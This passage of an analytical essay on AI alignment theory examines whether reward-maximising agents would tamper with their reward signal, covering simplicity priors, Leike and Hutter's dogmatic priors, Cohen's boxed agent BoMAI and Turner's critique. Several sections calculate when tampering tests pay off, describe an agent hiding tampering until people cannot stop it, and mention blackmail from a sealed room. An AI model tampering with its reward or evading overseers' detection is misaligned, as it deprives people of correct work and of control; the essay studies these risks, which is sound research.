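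Kosoy suggests that when designers have specified a reward function only partly, it could be filled in with the completion that has the shortest description. The description would consist of a program for the experiment that measures the reward and a program that scores the result. The camera's number probably has a slightly shorter description than the box's, because its experiment only involves reading the number, while the box's must first clear away anything in front of the box.

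## Does the ranking depend on the programming language or the prior?

The ranking depends on both when the gap between the two description lengths is small. Every description length so far has been measured in bits in some fixed programming language, with no reason to choose that language over another. While nobody disturbs the channel, the odds between the two hypotheses depend only on the gap, so changing the language can change which hypothesis the agent favours. Changing the prior can do the same, even if the language stays fixed.

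### The invariance theorem

The usual reply is that the choice of language hardly matters. Suppose U and V are two universal machines, which play the part of two programming languages. Any program for V will run on U if an interpreter for V comes first. So if V can print a string x from a program of n bits, U can print it from n bits plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction. This gives the invariance theorem:

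|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ constant, for every x

The constant is the length of the longer interpreter. It depends on U and V but not on x, so it is usually negligible for a string of a million bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that, by the same theorem, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes when a universal prior predicts a computable sequence of bits.

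The gap gets much less protection because it is a difference between two lengths, and each length can move. Let J be the combined length of the two interpreters. Then:

|gap on U − gap on V| ≤ J

A change of language can't reverse the sign of a gap larger than J, but it may reverse the sign of a smaller one. Suppose each interpreter takes 500 bits (an invented figure), so that J is 1,000. In the earlier examples, the gaps of −16,330 bits for the chess player and 4,960 bits for operator satisfaction spelled out in full would keep their signs. The theorem doesn't guarantee the signs of the smaller gaps, which are 2 bits for the number on the box, −15 bits for satisfaction when the world model has a variable for it, and −110 bits for the robot's ceiling camera.

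In most uses of the theorem, data eventually outweigh the constant. When two hypotheses make different predictions, the gap in evidence between them grows by some fraction of a bit per observation, and after enough observations the agent's starting language no longer matters. But the signal and world-state hypotheses predict the same rewards until the reading differs from the fact, so the constant can matter indefinitely.

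### Two languages that disagree

It is easy to build two languages that rank the hypotheses in opposite orders. Suppose both can refer to a world model W that contains the camera and the box. The first language has a 40-bit name for the number the camera records and a 2-bit instruction meaning "go back to what caused this". The second has a 40-bit name for the number on the box and a 2-bit instruction meaning "go forward to what this causes". Each language also has a 3-bit prefix meaning "read the rest in the other language".

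| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Number the camera sees | 40 bits | 42 bits |
| Number on the box | 42 bits | 40 bits |
| Gap | 2 | −2 |
| Prior odds, signal to world-state | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The 3-bit prefix is the interpreter in both directions, so J is 6, and the gap moves by 4. Neither language looks rigged, since one names things from the agent's end of the causal chain and the other from the far end.

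However large the gap between the two hypotheses, some language reverses it. Suppose a language V runs each program on U and then checks the output. If the output is the text of the signal hypothesis, V prints the text of the world-state hypothesis instead, and vice versa. Each hypothesis then has the same length on V that the other had on U. But V's interpreter has to contain both texts. If the gap on U was 4,960 bits, the gap on V is −4,960, and the theorem implies that the two interpreters total at least 9,920 bits. A language can reverse a large gap only if it has a lot of information about the longer hypothesis built in, as it would if "operator satisfaction" were one of its basic words.

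### What a bad language does to AIXI

The theorem covers description lengths and predictions, but not actions. Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI, the ideal agent that weights environments by a universal prior. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it corrects its mistakes as data come in. What AIXI sees depends on its actions, and it may never take the ones that would reveal its mistakes.

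Their first example is the *indifference prior*, for an agent that counts only the rewards from its first m steps. An ordinary universal machine is modified so that the first m bits of every program act as a mask. If there are two possible actions, the machine reverses the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1, before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks have equal weight, so for every program in which covering the lens brings reward, another program of equal weight gives the same reward for leaving the lens alone. Every course of action therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

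The second example, the *dogmatic prior*, bears more directly on tampering. For any computable policy (a rule that picks an action for every history) and any small number ε, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as AIXI follows the policy. If AIXI departs from the policy even once, the environment gives zero reward forever, which they call hell. They then define a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2. It is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

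While AIXI follows the policy, the hell environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, AIXI stays about 99% confident that any departure leads to hell. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most it can expect from departing is 0.01/1.01, a little under 0.01. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

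If a dogmatic prior is built around a policy that includes never touching the camera, and the box displays about 0.6 every day, AIXI never tries the sheet of paper, whichever hypothesis about reward it finds more probable. With a dogmatic prior built around a different policy, it would put up the paper on the first morning. A few tests with the paper would normally provide enough evidence to outweigh any modest gap in prior probability between the hypotheses, but the prior also determines whether the agent ever runs those tests.

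A common measure of an agent's intelligence is its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal Turing machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum if its own machine is badly chosen. They also conclude that some choices of machine for the measure let an agent that does nothing score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. This doesn't work on an AIXI that looks only one step ahead, because the prior relies on the threat of future punishment, which that agent ignores.

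Leike and Hutter built these machines to produce bad behavior, and the results don't show that an ordinary programming language would have the same effect. Leike and Hutter also don't discuss where reward comes from. But their results complicate Cohen's argument that capable agents are unlikely to be dogmatic, since on this measure capability also depends on the machine. His argument is safer if "capable" means useful to people in the real world, because developers can check that without choosing a universal machine.

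Extra exploration can remove the dependence on the machine. Leike and Hutter describe Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose long-run average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. To do this, it must take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Such an agent would presumably try the paper.

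### Is there a natural machine?

If one universal machine were the natural choice, the complexity gap between the two hypotheses on that machine could count as the real one. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find such a machine in 2010. He supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones. He then looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, which would have given the highest probability to machines that others can easily simulate, but no such distribution exists.

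One could also pick a reference machine and accept only machines with short interpreters to and from it. As Leike and Hutter point out, that leaves the choice of reference machine open. Judging by their figures, the test would probably also miss some bad machines. Running the reference machine on the indifference machine takes m extra bits, so the test would exclude the indifference machine if the agent has a long lifetime. But running the reference machine on the dogmatic machine takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is about 7 for ε = 0.01. The number of extra bits needed to run the dogmatic machine on the reference machine depends mainly on the policy, and a policy such as "always do nothing" has a short description.

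Recent work still treats the machine as a free choice. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines the universal prior relative to a fixed universal machine. The penalty for imitating another machine is the length of that machine's encoding.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar difficulty in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

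Which rule is simpler depends on which words are basic. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose a language has basic words for "grue" and for "bleen", which is "grue" with the two colours swapped. In that language, the definition of "green" mentions the date, because a thing is green if it is grue and somebody examines it before the date, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

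The camera and the box have the same structure. If a language has a basic word for the number on the box, it can define what the camera sees as that number, unless the lens is covered, in which case it is whatever is written on the cover. If the basic word is for what the camera sees, the language can define the number on the box as what the camera sees, unless the lens is covered, in which case it is what the camera would see with the lens uncovered. Neither exception has been tested by past data.

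Almost everybody agrees that "green" is the proper word for describing emeralds and that "grue" is contrived. People who think some vocabularies are more natural than others can use that agreement to explain why the green rule is better. They can't explain a preference between the camera's number and the box's number this way, because both are ordinary physical quantities and English has a short phrase for each.

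Cohen ran into Goodman's problem while designing BoMAI, his agent in a sealed room. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), he records that a draft of the safety proof relied on a "No Grue Assumption", originally called the Natural Prior Assumption, to exclude models that predict accurately for a while and then do something else. Wei Dai had suggested an example in which the shortest accurate predictor is a simple simulated universe where intelligent life evolves, works out how to predict the human operator, and later changes its predictions for its own purposes. The published proof uses a different prior and drops the assumption.

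### Does a learned world model supply the vocabulary?

One can reply that an advanced agent's vocabulary isn't arbitrary. The agent learns a world model W from millions of observations, and the quantities that W tracks become its basic words. A model that organises those observations badly will predict them badly or take many more bits. By the time the agent compares hypotheses about reward, experience has settled most of its vocabulary, so the language it started with hardly matters.

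This argument has considerable merit. W has to keep track of the number on the box even while the paper hides it, and a model that recorded only what cameras see would have to reconstruct the box from old pictures each time. So the observations favour models that represent the box in any reasonable programming language.

But the reply assumes that observations determine how W is organised as well as what it predicts. Suppose two versions of W make the same predictions. One stores the number on the box as a variable and calculates the camera's picture from it. The other stores the picture, along with whatever it needs to recover the number. In one language the first version takes 160,000 bits and the second takes 160,030, and in another language the order is reversed. Since observations can't distinguish the two versions, the starting language determines which is preferred. That also affects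 how long each rule for reward is, because a pointer to the box is shorter in the first version and a pointer to the picture is shorter in the second.

The reply also assumes that the agent can point to a quantity in W using about as few bits as W itself needs to use it. A program for a reward rule still has to specify a variable's address, and the starting language determines how many bits that takes. For the number on the box, where the gap is only a couple of bits, the addressing scheme alone could decide which hypothesis is shorter. A learned vocabulary helps more with large gaps. With one, the description of operator satisfaction is unlikely to differ in length by thousands of bits between two reasonable languages, provided that representing satisfaction helps W predict the agent's observations.

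### A prior that charges for memory

A designer can change what the prior penalises instead of looking for the right language. The most developed example is BoMAI, which maximises only its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps. Its effects on the outside world can't change the rewards it maximises, because the operator has already entered them.

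This argument has a gap because, as Cohen and colleagues recognised, if nobody has ever tampered with the memory cell that stores the reward, the data can't show whether reward is what the operator gives or what the computer has stored. Even a slight advantage for the wrong hypothesis would determine BoMAI's behaviour, because BoMAI acts on its single most probable model rather than averaging over all of them, as AIXI does.

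Cohen and colleagues do not argue that either hypothesis has the shorter description. In the version published in 2020, they don't specify how a model's weight depends on its program, because the safety proof doesn't need it, but they do make the weight depend on working memory.

Each world model is a Turing machine with five tapes. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and it writes observations and rewards on a third. The other two are for working memory. One has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and the other is unlimited. During an episode the machine can't move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes it can, but it can't write any observations or rewards. The prior multiplies a model's weight by

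β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

A model can therefore stop simulating the outside world during an episode and compute what happened there afterward, using the unlimited tape. Meanwhile, it has to simulate only the room, which has a limited number of possible states. If a model makes the reward depend on tampering outside, it can't postpone this computation, because it has to write the reward before the episode ends. It has to compute in advance, within the ℓ cells, what the operator will do after leaving the room.

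Suppose the stored-reward model needs 20 extra memory cells but its program is 60 bits shorter. (The figures are invented.) Suppose also that the prior multiplies a model's weight by β for each cell and by 1/2 for each bit of program. With β = 1/2, each extra cell offsets one bit of program length, so the stored-reward model is still ahead by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one. With β = 1/16, each extra cell offsets four bits, so it falls behind by 20 bits, or about a million to one. A small enough β can outweigh any finite difference in program length, as long as the unwanted model needs more memory.

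A small β also slows learning. If the true model needs half a million more cells than a crude approximation, then at β = 1/16 it starts two million bits behind, and BoMAI will use the approximation until the approximation's mistakes add up to two million bits.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues revised the prior to also count a machine's internal states, since a machine can use them as memory. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. The revised prior also divides the weight for each number of states equally among the machines with that number. This reintroduces a preference for simple algorithms, but the safety result still depends on the penalty for memory.

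### The theorem on eventual benignity

The proof needs exact definitions of "benign" and "accurate". A world model *models* a feature of the real world, such as the reward the operator enters, if its rewards have the same probabilities as that feature for every possible sequence of actions. A world model is *benign* if it models some feature that does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have influenced. A model whose rewards correspond to nothing recognisable is not benign. A model is *accurate to within ε* if its probabilities for the entire future, given how BoMAI actually behaves, are never off by more than ε.

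In these terms, the Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model. The proof has three steps.

1. With probability one, BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes accurate to within ε and stays so.
2. As β approaches zero, the probability that this model eventually uses no more memory than the true one approaches one.
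3. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must be benign.

The second step pools all the models that use more memory than the true one. The pooled models may fit the data better than the true model by luck, but the probability that they keep returning to a 1,000-fold lead is at most 1 in 1,000. So if β is small enough that they start more than 1,000-fold behind, the probability that they keep returning to the top is also at most 1 in 1,000.

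The assumption might fail because a model counts as accurate if it predicts correctly for the actions BoMAI actually takes, while the true model has to predict the room correctly after every possible action. If BoMAI never asks the operator about chemistry, an accurate model needn't represent how the operator would answer, and it could use the freed memory to model the outside world. Such a model might use less memory than the true model without being benign. A benign model could leave out the same information, so the prior might still favour the benign model, but the proof would no longer apply.

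### The check on control tasks

The ten control tasks mentioned earlier come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks with a public leaderboard, as of September 3, 2019. Cohen and colleagues used them to test a looser version of the assumption, namely that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. The table lists the smallest above-median network for each task. It uses layer width as a proxy for memory and the number of values in the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. It omits tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because pixel count is a poor guide to the environment's size.

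| Task | Values in the state | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width generally rises with the size of the state, but Pendulum needs less than MountainCarContinuous, which has a smaller state, and Walker2d needs no more than Acrobot. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have answered the question.

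The network sizes on the leaderboard are weak evidence of how small a network that predicts the environment can be. Several entries use methods such as deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates how good each action is and doesn't predict the environment. Programmers also tend to pick layer widths by habit, which may be why 64 appears three times, so even the smallest entry may be much wider than it needs to be.

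### What the result leaves open

The theorem shows that BoMAI's models are eventually benign, but it gives no bound on how long that takes. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the early period. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter argued that a result about the distant future doesn't need a special prior. A wrong model loses weight each time the agent acts on it and its prediction fails, so this can happen only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't rely on the agent trying dangerous things along the way. The exchange was about a draft with a different prior, but the published theorem has the same form and still allows a finite number of bad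 episodes.

The commenter's argument also requires an intact record of rewards, and Cohen and colleagues likewise assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. If somebody altered the memory cell, the agent's record would contain the altered number. The stored-reward hypothesis would predict that number correctly, and the hypothesis that reward is what the operator gives would not. The memory penalty can keep an agent from wanting to alter the cell as an experiment, but it would not change which hypothesis predicts the result correctly.

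Inside the room, BoMAI still has a strong incentive to influence the operator, because it gains from convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this problem tolerable, since people can find the errors later and adjust the set-up. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

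The result also depends on a room that lets no information out. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. BoMAI also needs far more computation than any real computer could provide, because it has to consider a model of the entire world along with a vast number of other models.

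### Priors that charge for time

A prior can also penalise running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced such a *speed prior* in 2002, and Filan, Leike and Hutter improved it in 2016. Early drafts of BoMAI also used a time penalty, combined with a preference for models whose machines have short descriptions. If an accurate simulation of an episode takes 10¹⁵ steps and β is 0.999, this penalty divides the simulation's weight by about e to the power of 10¹². In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that a program could avoid the penalty. With a few extra bits, it could compute the answers for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table, because the draft penalised looking answers up but not building the table. The penalty would then have no real effect until N was impractically large. Cohen agreed and changed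 the prior, and later replaced the time penalty with the one on memory.

For the camera and the box, a time penalty probably favours the world-state hypothesis slightly. A simulation that runs forward in time reaches the number on the box before it reaches the camera's picture, so a rule that reads the box can skip simulating the lens and the character-recognition software. This saves nothing if the agent has to predict the picture anyway, as one of its observations. The penalty can also favour the signal hypothesis when W contains the fact in a form that takes a long time to decode. For example, it may take longer to work out whether the operator is satisfied than to work out what the operator will write on the card.

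## How many bits of difference would change what the agent does?

A different language or prior may change the difference in length between the two hypotheses by a few bits or by hundreds, but this matters only if it changes what the agent does. An agent that plans far ahead and can test with little loss has reason to try tampering even when the signal hypothesis is longer. A short calculation shows how many bits longer it can be before the agent no longer has reason to try.

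### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose an agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of p. Testing it with a sheet of paper costs C units of reward, because the agent could have spent the time on useful work. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent finds out and tampers from then on, which brings it G more reward in total than carrying on as before. If the world-state hypothesis is true, the agent goes back to work and has lost only C. The test therefore raises expected reward when

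p × G > C

If these are the only two candidates and the signal hypothesis is d bits longer, p is close to 2⁻ᵈ. The condition becomes

d < log₂(G ÷ C)

The exact limit is log₂(G ÷ C − 1), which is noticeably different only when G is not much larger than C.

G depends on the agent's horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it cares about. Suppose tampering would add 0.1 to the reward at every step and a test would lose the agent 1 unit of reward (both figures are invented). Over a million steps, G is 100,000, so the agent will test a signal hypothesis up to about 17 bits longer. Over a billion steps, the limit is about 27 bits. Over five steps, G is 0.5, so the agent would lose reward overall by testing even if the signal hypothesis were true. Doubling the horizon adds one bit to the limit, and so does halving the reward lost to the test.

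The threshold T in Assumption 3, which the earlier examples fixed at 30 bits, is therefore log₂(G ÷ C) and varies from agent to agent. The table uses the same values of G and C for the earlier cases in which the signal hypothesis was longer.

| Case | Extra bits in the signal hypothesis | Horizon at which a test pays |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's satisfaction, when W has a variable for it | 15 | 330,000 steps |
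| Chess player with a pre-trained world model | 20 | 10 million steps |
| Cohen's odds of a billion to one | 30 | 10 billion steps |
| Robot with cups, ceiling camera | 110 | 10³⁴ steps |
| Chess player that knows only chess | 16,330 | 10⁴⁹¹⁷ steps |

Ten billion steps take about 317 years at one step per second, but less than four months at a thousand steps per second. No realistic horizon is long enough for the last two cases.

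In Cohen's example of an agent that shouldn't bother to test, the odds are a billion to one and the horizon is only five rewards. If no reward exceeds 1, the agent can gain at most 5, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent gives up less than about five billionths of a unit of reward to run it. At even odds, the same agent could reasonably give up as much as 2.5 units.

### Testing compared with tampering for good

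Because the familiar argument leaves out the option of testing, it works only if the signal hypothesis is shorter. Suppose the agent must either tamper permanently or leave the channel alone, and that tampering permanently means neglecting the box, which would lose the agent 0.3 per step if the world-state hypothesis were true. With the same gain of 0.1 per step, the agent tampers only if it considers the signal hypothesis at least three times as probable as the world-state hypothesis. The signal hypothesis must therefore be about 1.6 bits shorter, whatever the horizon.

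Over a million steps, an agent that wrongly believes the signal hypothesis loses 300,000 units of reward if it commits to tampering, but only 1 if it runs a test first. Without a test, acting on the signal hypothesis is worthwhile only if that hypothesis is at least 1.6 bits shorter than the rule about the world. Running a test is worthwhile even if the signal hypothesis is up to 17 bits longer, so the familiar argument no longer needs its third premise.

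### Short horizons

Many agents have no fixed last step but discount later rewards. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines an agent's *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which only a chosen small fraction of the total weight on future rewards remains. In the paper's experiments, each step counted 99% as much as the one before. The weights then add up to 100, and the effective horizon is 459 steps if the chosen fraction is 1%. With a gain of 0.1 per step, G is 10, so the agent tolerates a difference of about three bits.

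The simulated agents typically planned only six steps ahead, because searching further took too much computation. An agent with that limit would expect at most 0.6 reward from tampering, so it would not give up 1 for a test.

Cohen considers a short horizon a straightforward way to make Assumption 4 fail, because a test then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. But in the Hear This Idea interview he warns that an agent meant to maximise its reward over the next hour might gain by breaking the clock that ends the hour. Designers who choose a horizon should therefore ask how long breaking the clock would take, which may be much less time than seizing control of the world.

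### When people might notice the test

The expected loss from a test also includes the reward the agent would miss if people noticed and switched it off. Suppose it normally earns 0.6 per step, and each test carries a 1% chance of permanent shutdown. Over a million steps, that risk lowers the expected reward by 6,000, and the limit falls from 17 bits to about four. With this risk, a longer horizon doesn't raise the limit, which is still about four bits at a billion steps, because the agent has more future reward to lose as well as more to gain.

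The probability of shutdown would have to be below one in 600,000 over a million steps, or one in 600 million over a billion, for the expected loss from shutdown to be smaller than the loss from the test itself. An agent with a longer horizon should therefore be more willing to test when it is safe and more careful to avoid being caught.

Cohen agrees that people would switch off an agent they saw tampering. He concludes that an agent that intended to tamper would avoid doing anything recognisable as tampering until people could no longer stop it. He also expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that require little sacrifice. He thinks anyone who claims that every experiment open to the agent would require a large sacrifice has to argue for it in each setting.

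This reply is strong for an agent much more capable than the people watching it. Such an agent might test the camera for a fraction of a second, or learn the answer without doing anything by waiting for a cleaner's cloth to cover the lens. The reply is weaker if the agent can't tell who is watching or what they would notice. That agent may also doubt that it could keep up the tampering after a successful test. If it puts its chance of doing so at one in a thousand, G shrinks by a factor of a thousand and the limit falls by another ten bits.

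Some agents explore without making this trade-off. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected reward eventually approaches the best possible in every environment it considers. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, such agents must "try everything" infinitely often. Eventually every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. No finite description-length handicap would stop such an agent from testing, though the agent might break something irreplaceable first.

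### A cautious agent

The rule p × G > C assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that instead chooses the policy with the best worst case among its most probable world models. It adds models to this set, starting with the most probable, until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.

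Cohen and Hutter apply this to an agent unsure whether its reward is the number somebody enters at a keyboard or the operators' satisfaction. They say an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting with the keyboard. If the pessimistic agent's collection includes both models, the value it assigns to seizing the keyboard is no higher than the value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably low.

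The difference in length determines whether the agent keeps both hypotheses in its collection. With only these two candidates, an agent with β = 95% drops the world-state hypothesis once the odds against it pass 19 to 1, which happens when the signal hypothesis is about 4.2 bits shorter. In general, the limit is log₂(β ÷ (1 − β)) bits, or about 20 bits for β = 99.9999%. If the signal hypothesis were hundreds of bits shorter, an agent with either value of β would drop the world-state hypothesis.

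Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem doesn't rely on the world-state hypothesis. For any event that a sufficiently efficient program can detect from the agent's history, the agent's models include a copy of the true model, changed so that reward is zero forever after the event. Until the event happens, the copy and the true model make the same predictions, so their relative weights stay the same. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the collection, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks a human mentor to choose the action.

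The theorem can require β to be very close to 1. Suppose the copy is 20 bits longer than the true model, and the true model starts with a weight of 1/2. To guarantee at most a 1% chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, the theorem requires 1 − β to be about five billionths or less. A starting weight of 1/2 is also generous for a model of the whole world, although Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which the mentor chooses the actions could raise the true model's weight.

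They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, so this degree of caution doesn't make it useless. They offer the argument about the keyboard only as informal motivation.

Cohen replies on caution that he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that recognise the value of information, unless somebody deliberately designs them otherwise. His optimistic estimates, given alongside those for his other assumptions, are a 40% chance that Assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of agents, a 10% chance that it fails for at least 80%, and a 5% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

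### An agent that has stopped learning

A test is useless to an agent that can't learn from the result. Cohen considers an agent that no longer receives rewards, knows this, and maximises the reward it would get if it still received any. He treats the cost of its test as infinite, which makes Assumption 4 fail, and concedes that he could have made it a separate assumption that a test exists.

Such an agent may still tamper, because it always keeps some weight on both hypotheses and maximises the weighted average. Cohen expects a sufficiently capable one to put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. Suppose the sign and its protection take only 1 unit of reward away from work on the box, and would bring 100,000 if the signal hypothesis were true. The agent would then tamper even if the signal hypothesis were up to 17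 bits longer than the other, the same limit as if it could run a test. The signal hypothesis would have to be 1.6 bits shorter, as before, only if tampering meant neglecting the box.

Cohen still thinks designs like this may be promising, because the agent never becomes certain that only the camera matters. But the agent also can't keep refining its understanding of its goal, and he doubts that many developers would give up continual learning without a good reason.

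### Acting on one model at a time

All of these calculations except the pessimistic agent's average over hypotheses, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1% can still change the plan. Some agents act on a single model instead. The *MDL agent*, named after minimum description length, selects the simplest probable model that its experience hasn't falsified and behaves as if that model were true. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives a version for models in a fixed order. The agent follows the best policy for the first model until something happens that is impossible under that model, then moves on to the next. BoMAI, designed by Cohen and colleagues, also acts on a single model, except during episodes when a human mentor chooses its actions.

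For an agent like this, only the sign of the difference in length between the hypotheses matters, as long as the evidence fits both equally well. If the signal hypothesis is one bit longer, the agent acts as though the world-state hypothesis were certain, so it expects to learn nothing from a test and won't give up anything to run one, even with a horizon of a billion steps. If the signal hypothesis is one bit shorter, the agent tampers as soon as it sees a way to gain from it.

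*Thompson sampling* also uses one model at a time but picks it at random, with probabilities given by the models' current weights. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent that acts on the chosen model for one effective horizon and then draws again. If the signal hypothesis is 15 bits longer, the agent picks it about once in 33,000 draws. At 459 steps per draw, the agent would take about 15 million steps on average to first act on the signal hypothesis. The extra bits delay this test but don't prevent it, and the reward the agent might lose by testing doesn't affect the draw.

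The table compares these agents, assuming the earlier gain and cost, a million-step horizon for the averaging agent, and no risk of shutdown.

| Agent | Signal hypothesis 10 bits longer | 1 bit longer | 1 bit shorter | 10 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over both hypotheses | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Uses the most probable model | Leaves the channel alone | Leaves it alone | Tampers | Tampers |
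| Thompson sampling, first draw | 0.1% chance of tampering | 33% | 67% | 99.9% |
| Pessimistic, β = 95% | Leaves the channel alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Tampers |

An agent that acts on one model can still explore if it can quickly rule out wrong models. Aslanides and colleagues placed an MDL agent in a small maze where one tile dispensed reward, and ordered its hypotheses so that tiles near the start came first. When that tile gave reward every time, the MDL agent did much better than an AIXI-like agent that gave every tile the same starting weight. Each time the MDL agent reached the tile it was testing and received nothing, it ruled that tile out and moved on to the next.

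A wrong world-state hypothesis doesn't fail in this way, so the agent switches to the signal hypothesis only if an accident, such as a cloth over the lens, makes the reading differ from the number on the box.

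## Does the argument apply to trained neural networks?

The argument applies to trained networks only loosely. It is about an agent that holds explicit hypotheses about reward and gives each one a starting probability based on its length. A trained network need not do either.

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the network assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A separate program then computes the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make actions followed by high reward more likely in similar situations.

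The reward goes to the training algorithm, and the network may never receive it as an input. Training could therefore teach a network to raise the number on the magic box without the network representing the camera or the reward. The familiar argument's first premise would then be false, because the network would have no hypotheses about reward to weigh. Its fifth premise would also be false, because the network wouldn't choose actions by calculating expected reward.

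### Reward as a cause of habits

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) develops this into an objection that owes much to conversations with Quintin Pope. Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that the agent needn't end up wanting reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is mostly processing facts about trash at those moments, so training strengthens the computations that find trash and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but that would make it more inclined to press buttons, and its training so far has given it no reason to want that.

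Pope adds that the robot might still seize the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Its reason for tampering would then not depend on the signal hypothesis, so it wouldn't matter which of the two hypotheses is shorter.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. This is close to the familiar argument's second premise, that both hypotheses fit the past equally well. Turner accepts that they fit equally well but expects the agent's existing concepts to determine what it learns to seek. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves can easily learn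 to run from large furry animals in general.

Turner agrees that AIXI would pursue reward, but doubts that systems trained by reinforcement learning approach AIXI as they improve. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a learned world model. The objection therefore doesn't affect the earlier calculations about AIXI, and it is weaker for a network that does plan with such a model.

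### Unfamiliar video games

Cohen's reply relies on his video-game example, in which the agent has to work out what earns reward in each new game. Training can't give the network the right habits for a game it has never played. Cohen takes maximising reward to mean treating the score as evidence about the goal. He says in the Hear This Idea interview that if the agent is a neural network, its computation from input to output has to include something that looks like hypothesis testing.

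Cohen put the example to the objectors on Twitter. According to his essay, they replied that the agent could, like people, start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revise them for the game at hand. Cohen thinks this is the same strategy in different words, since reward is the measure of success in these games.

Cohen seems right about the games, but it's less clear what follows for other settings. He argues that a network that has found it effective in games to investigate the source of its score would at least consider doing so elsewhere, and would find it effective there too. But a person can chase points all evening and not care about them the next morning. A network might likewise use this strategy only in tasks that call for it.

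Cohen can also restate the objection in his own terms. He would describe a chess agent that "just wants to win" as believing that reward comes from winning, a belief that he says requires an "enormous inductive bias". Turner's trash-collecting robot would then be a case where Assumption 3 fails, as if the signal hypothesis were far too long for the robot to consider. But the robot's bias comes from what training happened to strengthen, and comparing program lengths would not reveal it. Cohen's reply makes it plausible that capable networks form something like hypotheses about their score, but it gives no reason to think that they favour the shorter ones.

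### Short programs and easy functions

A simplicity prior gives a short program a high weight however hard it is to find. But training changes the network's existing parameters in small steps, so it favours functions that the network can easily represent and can reach through a series of small improvements.

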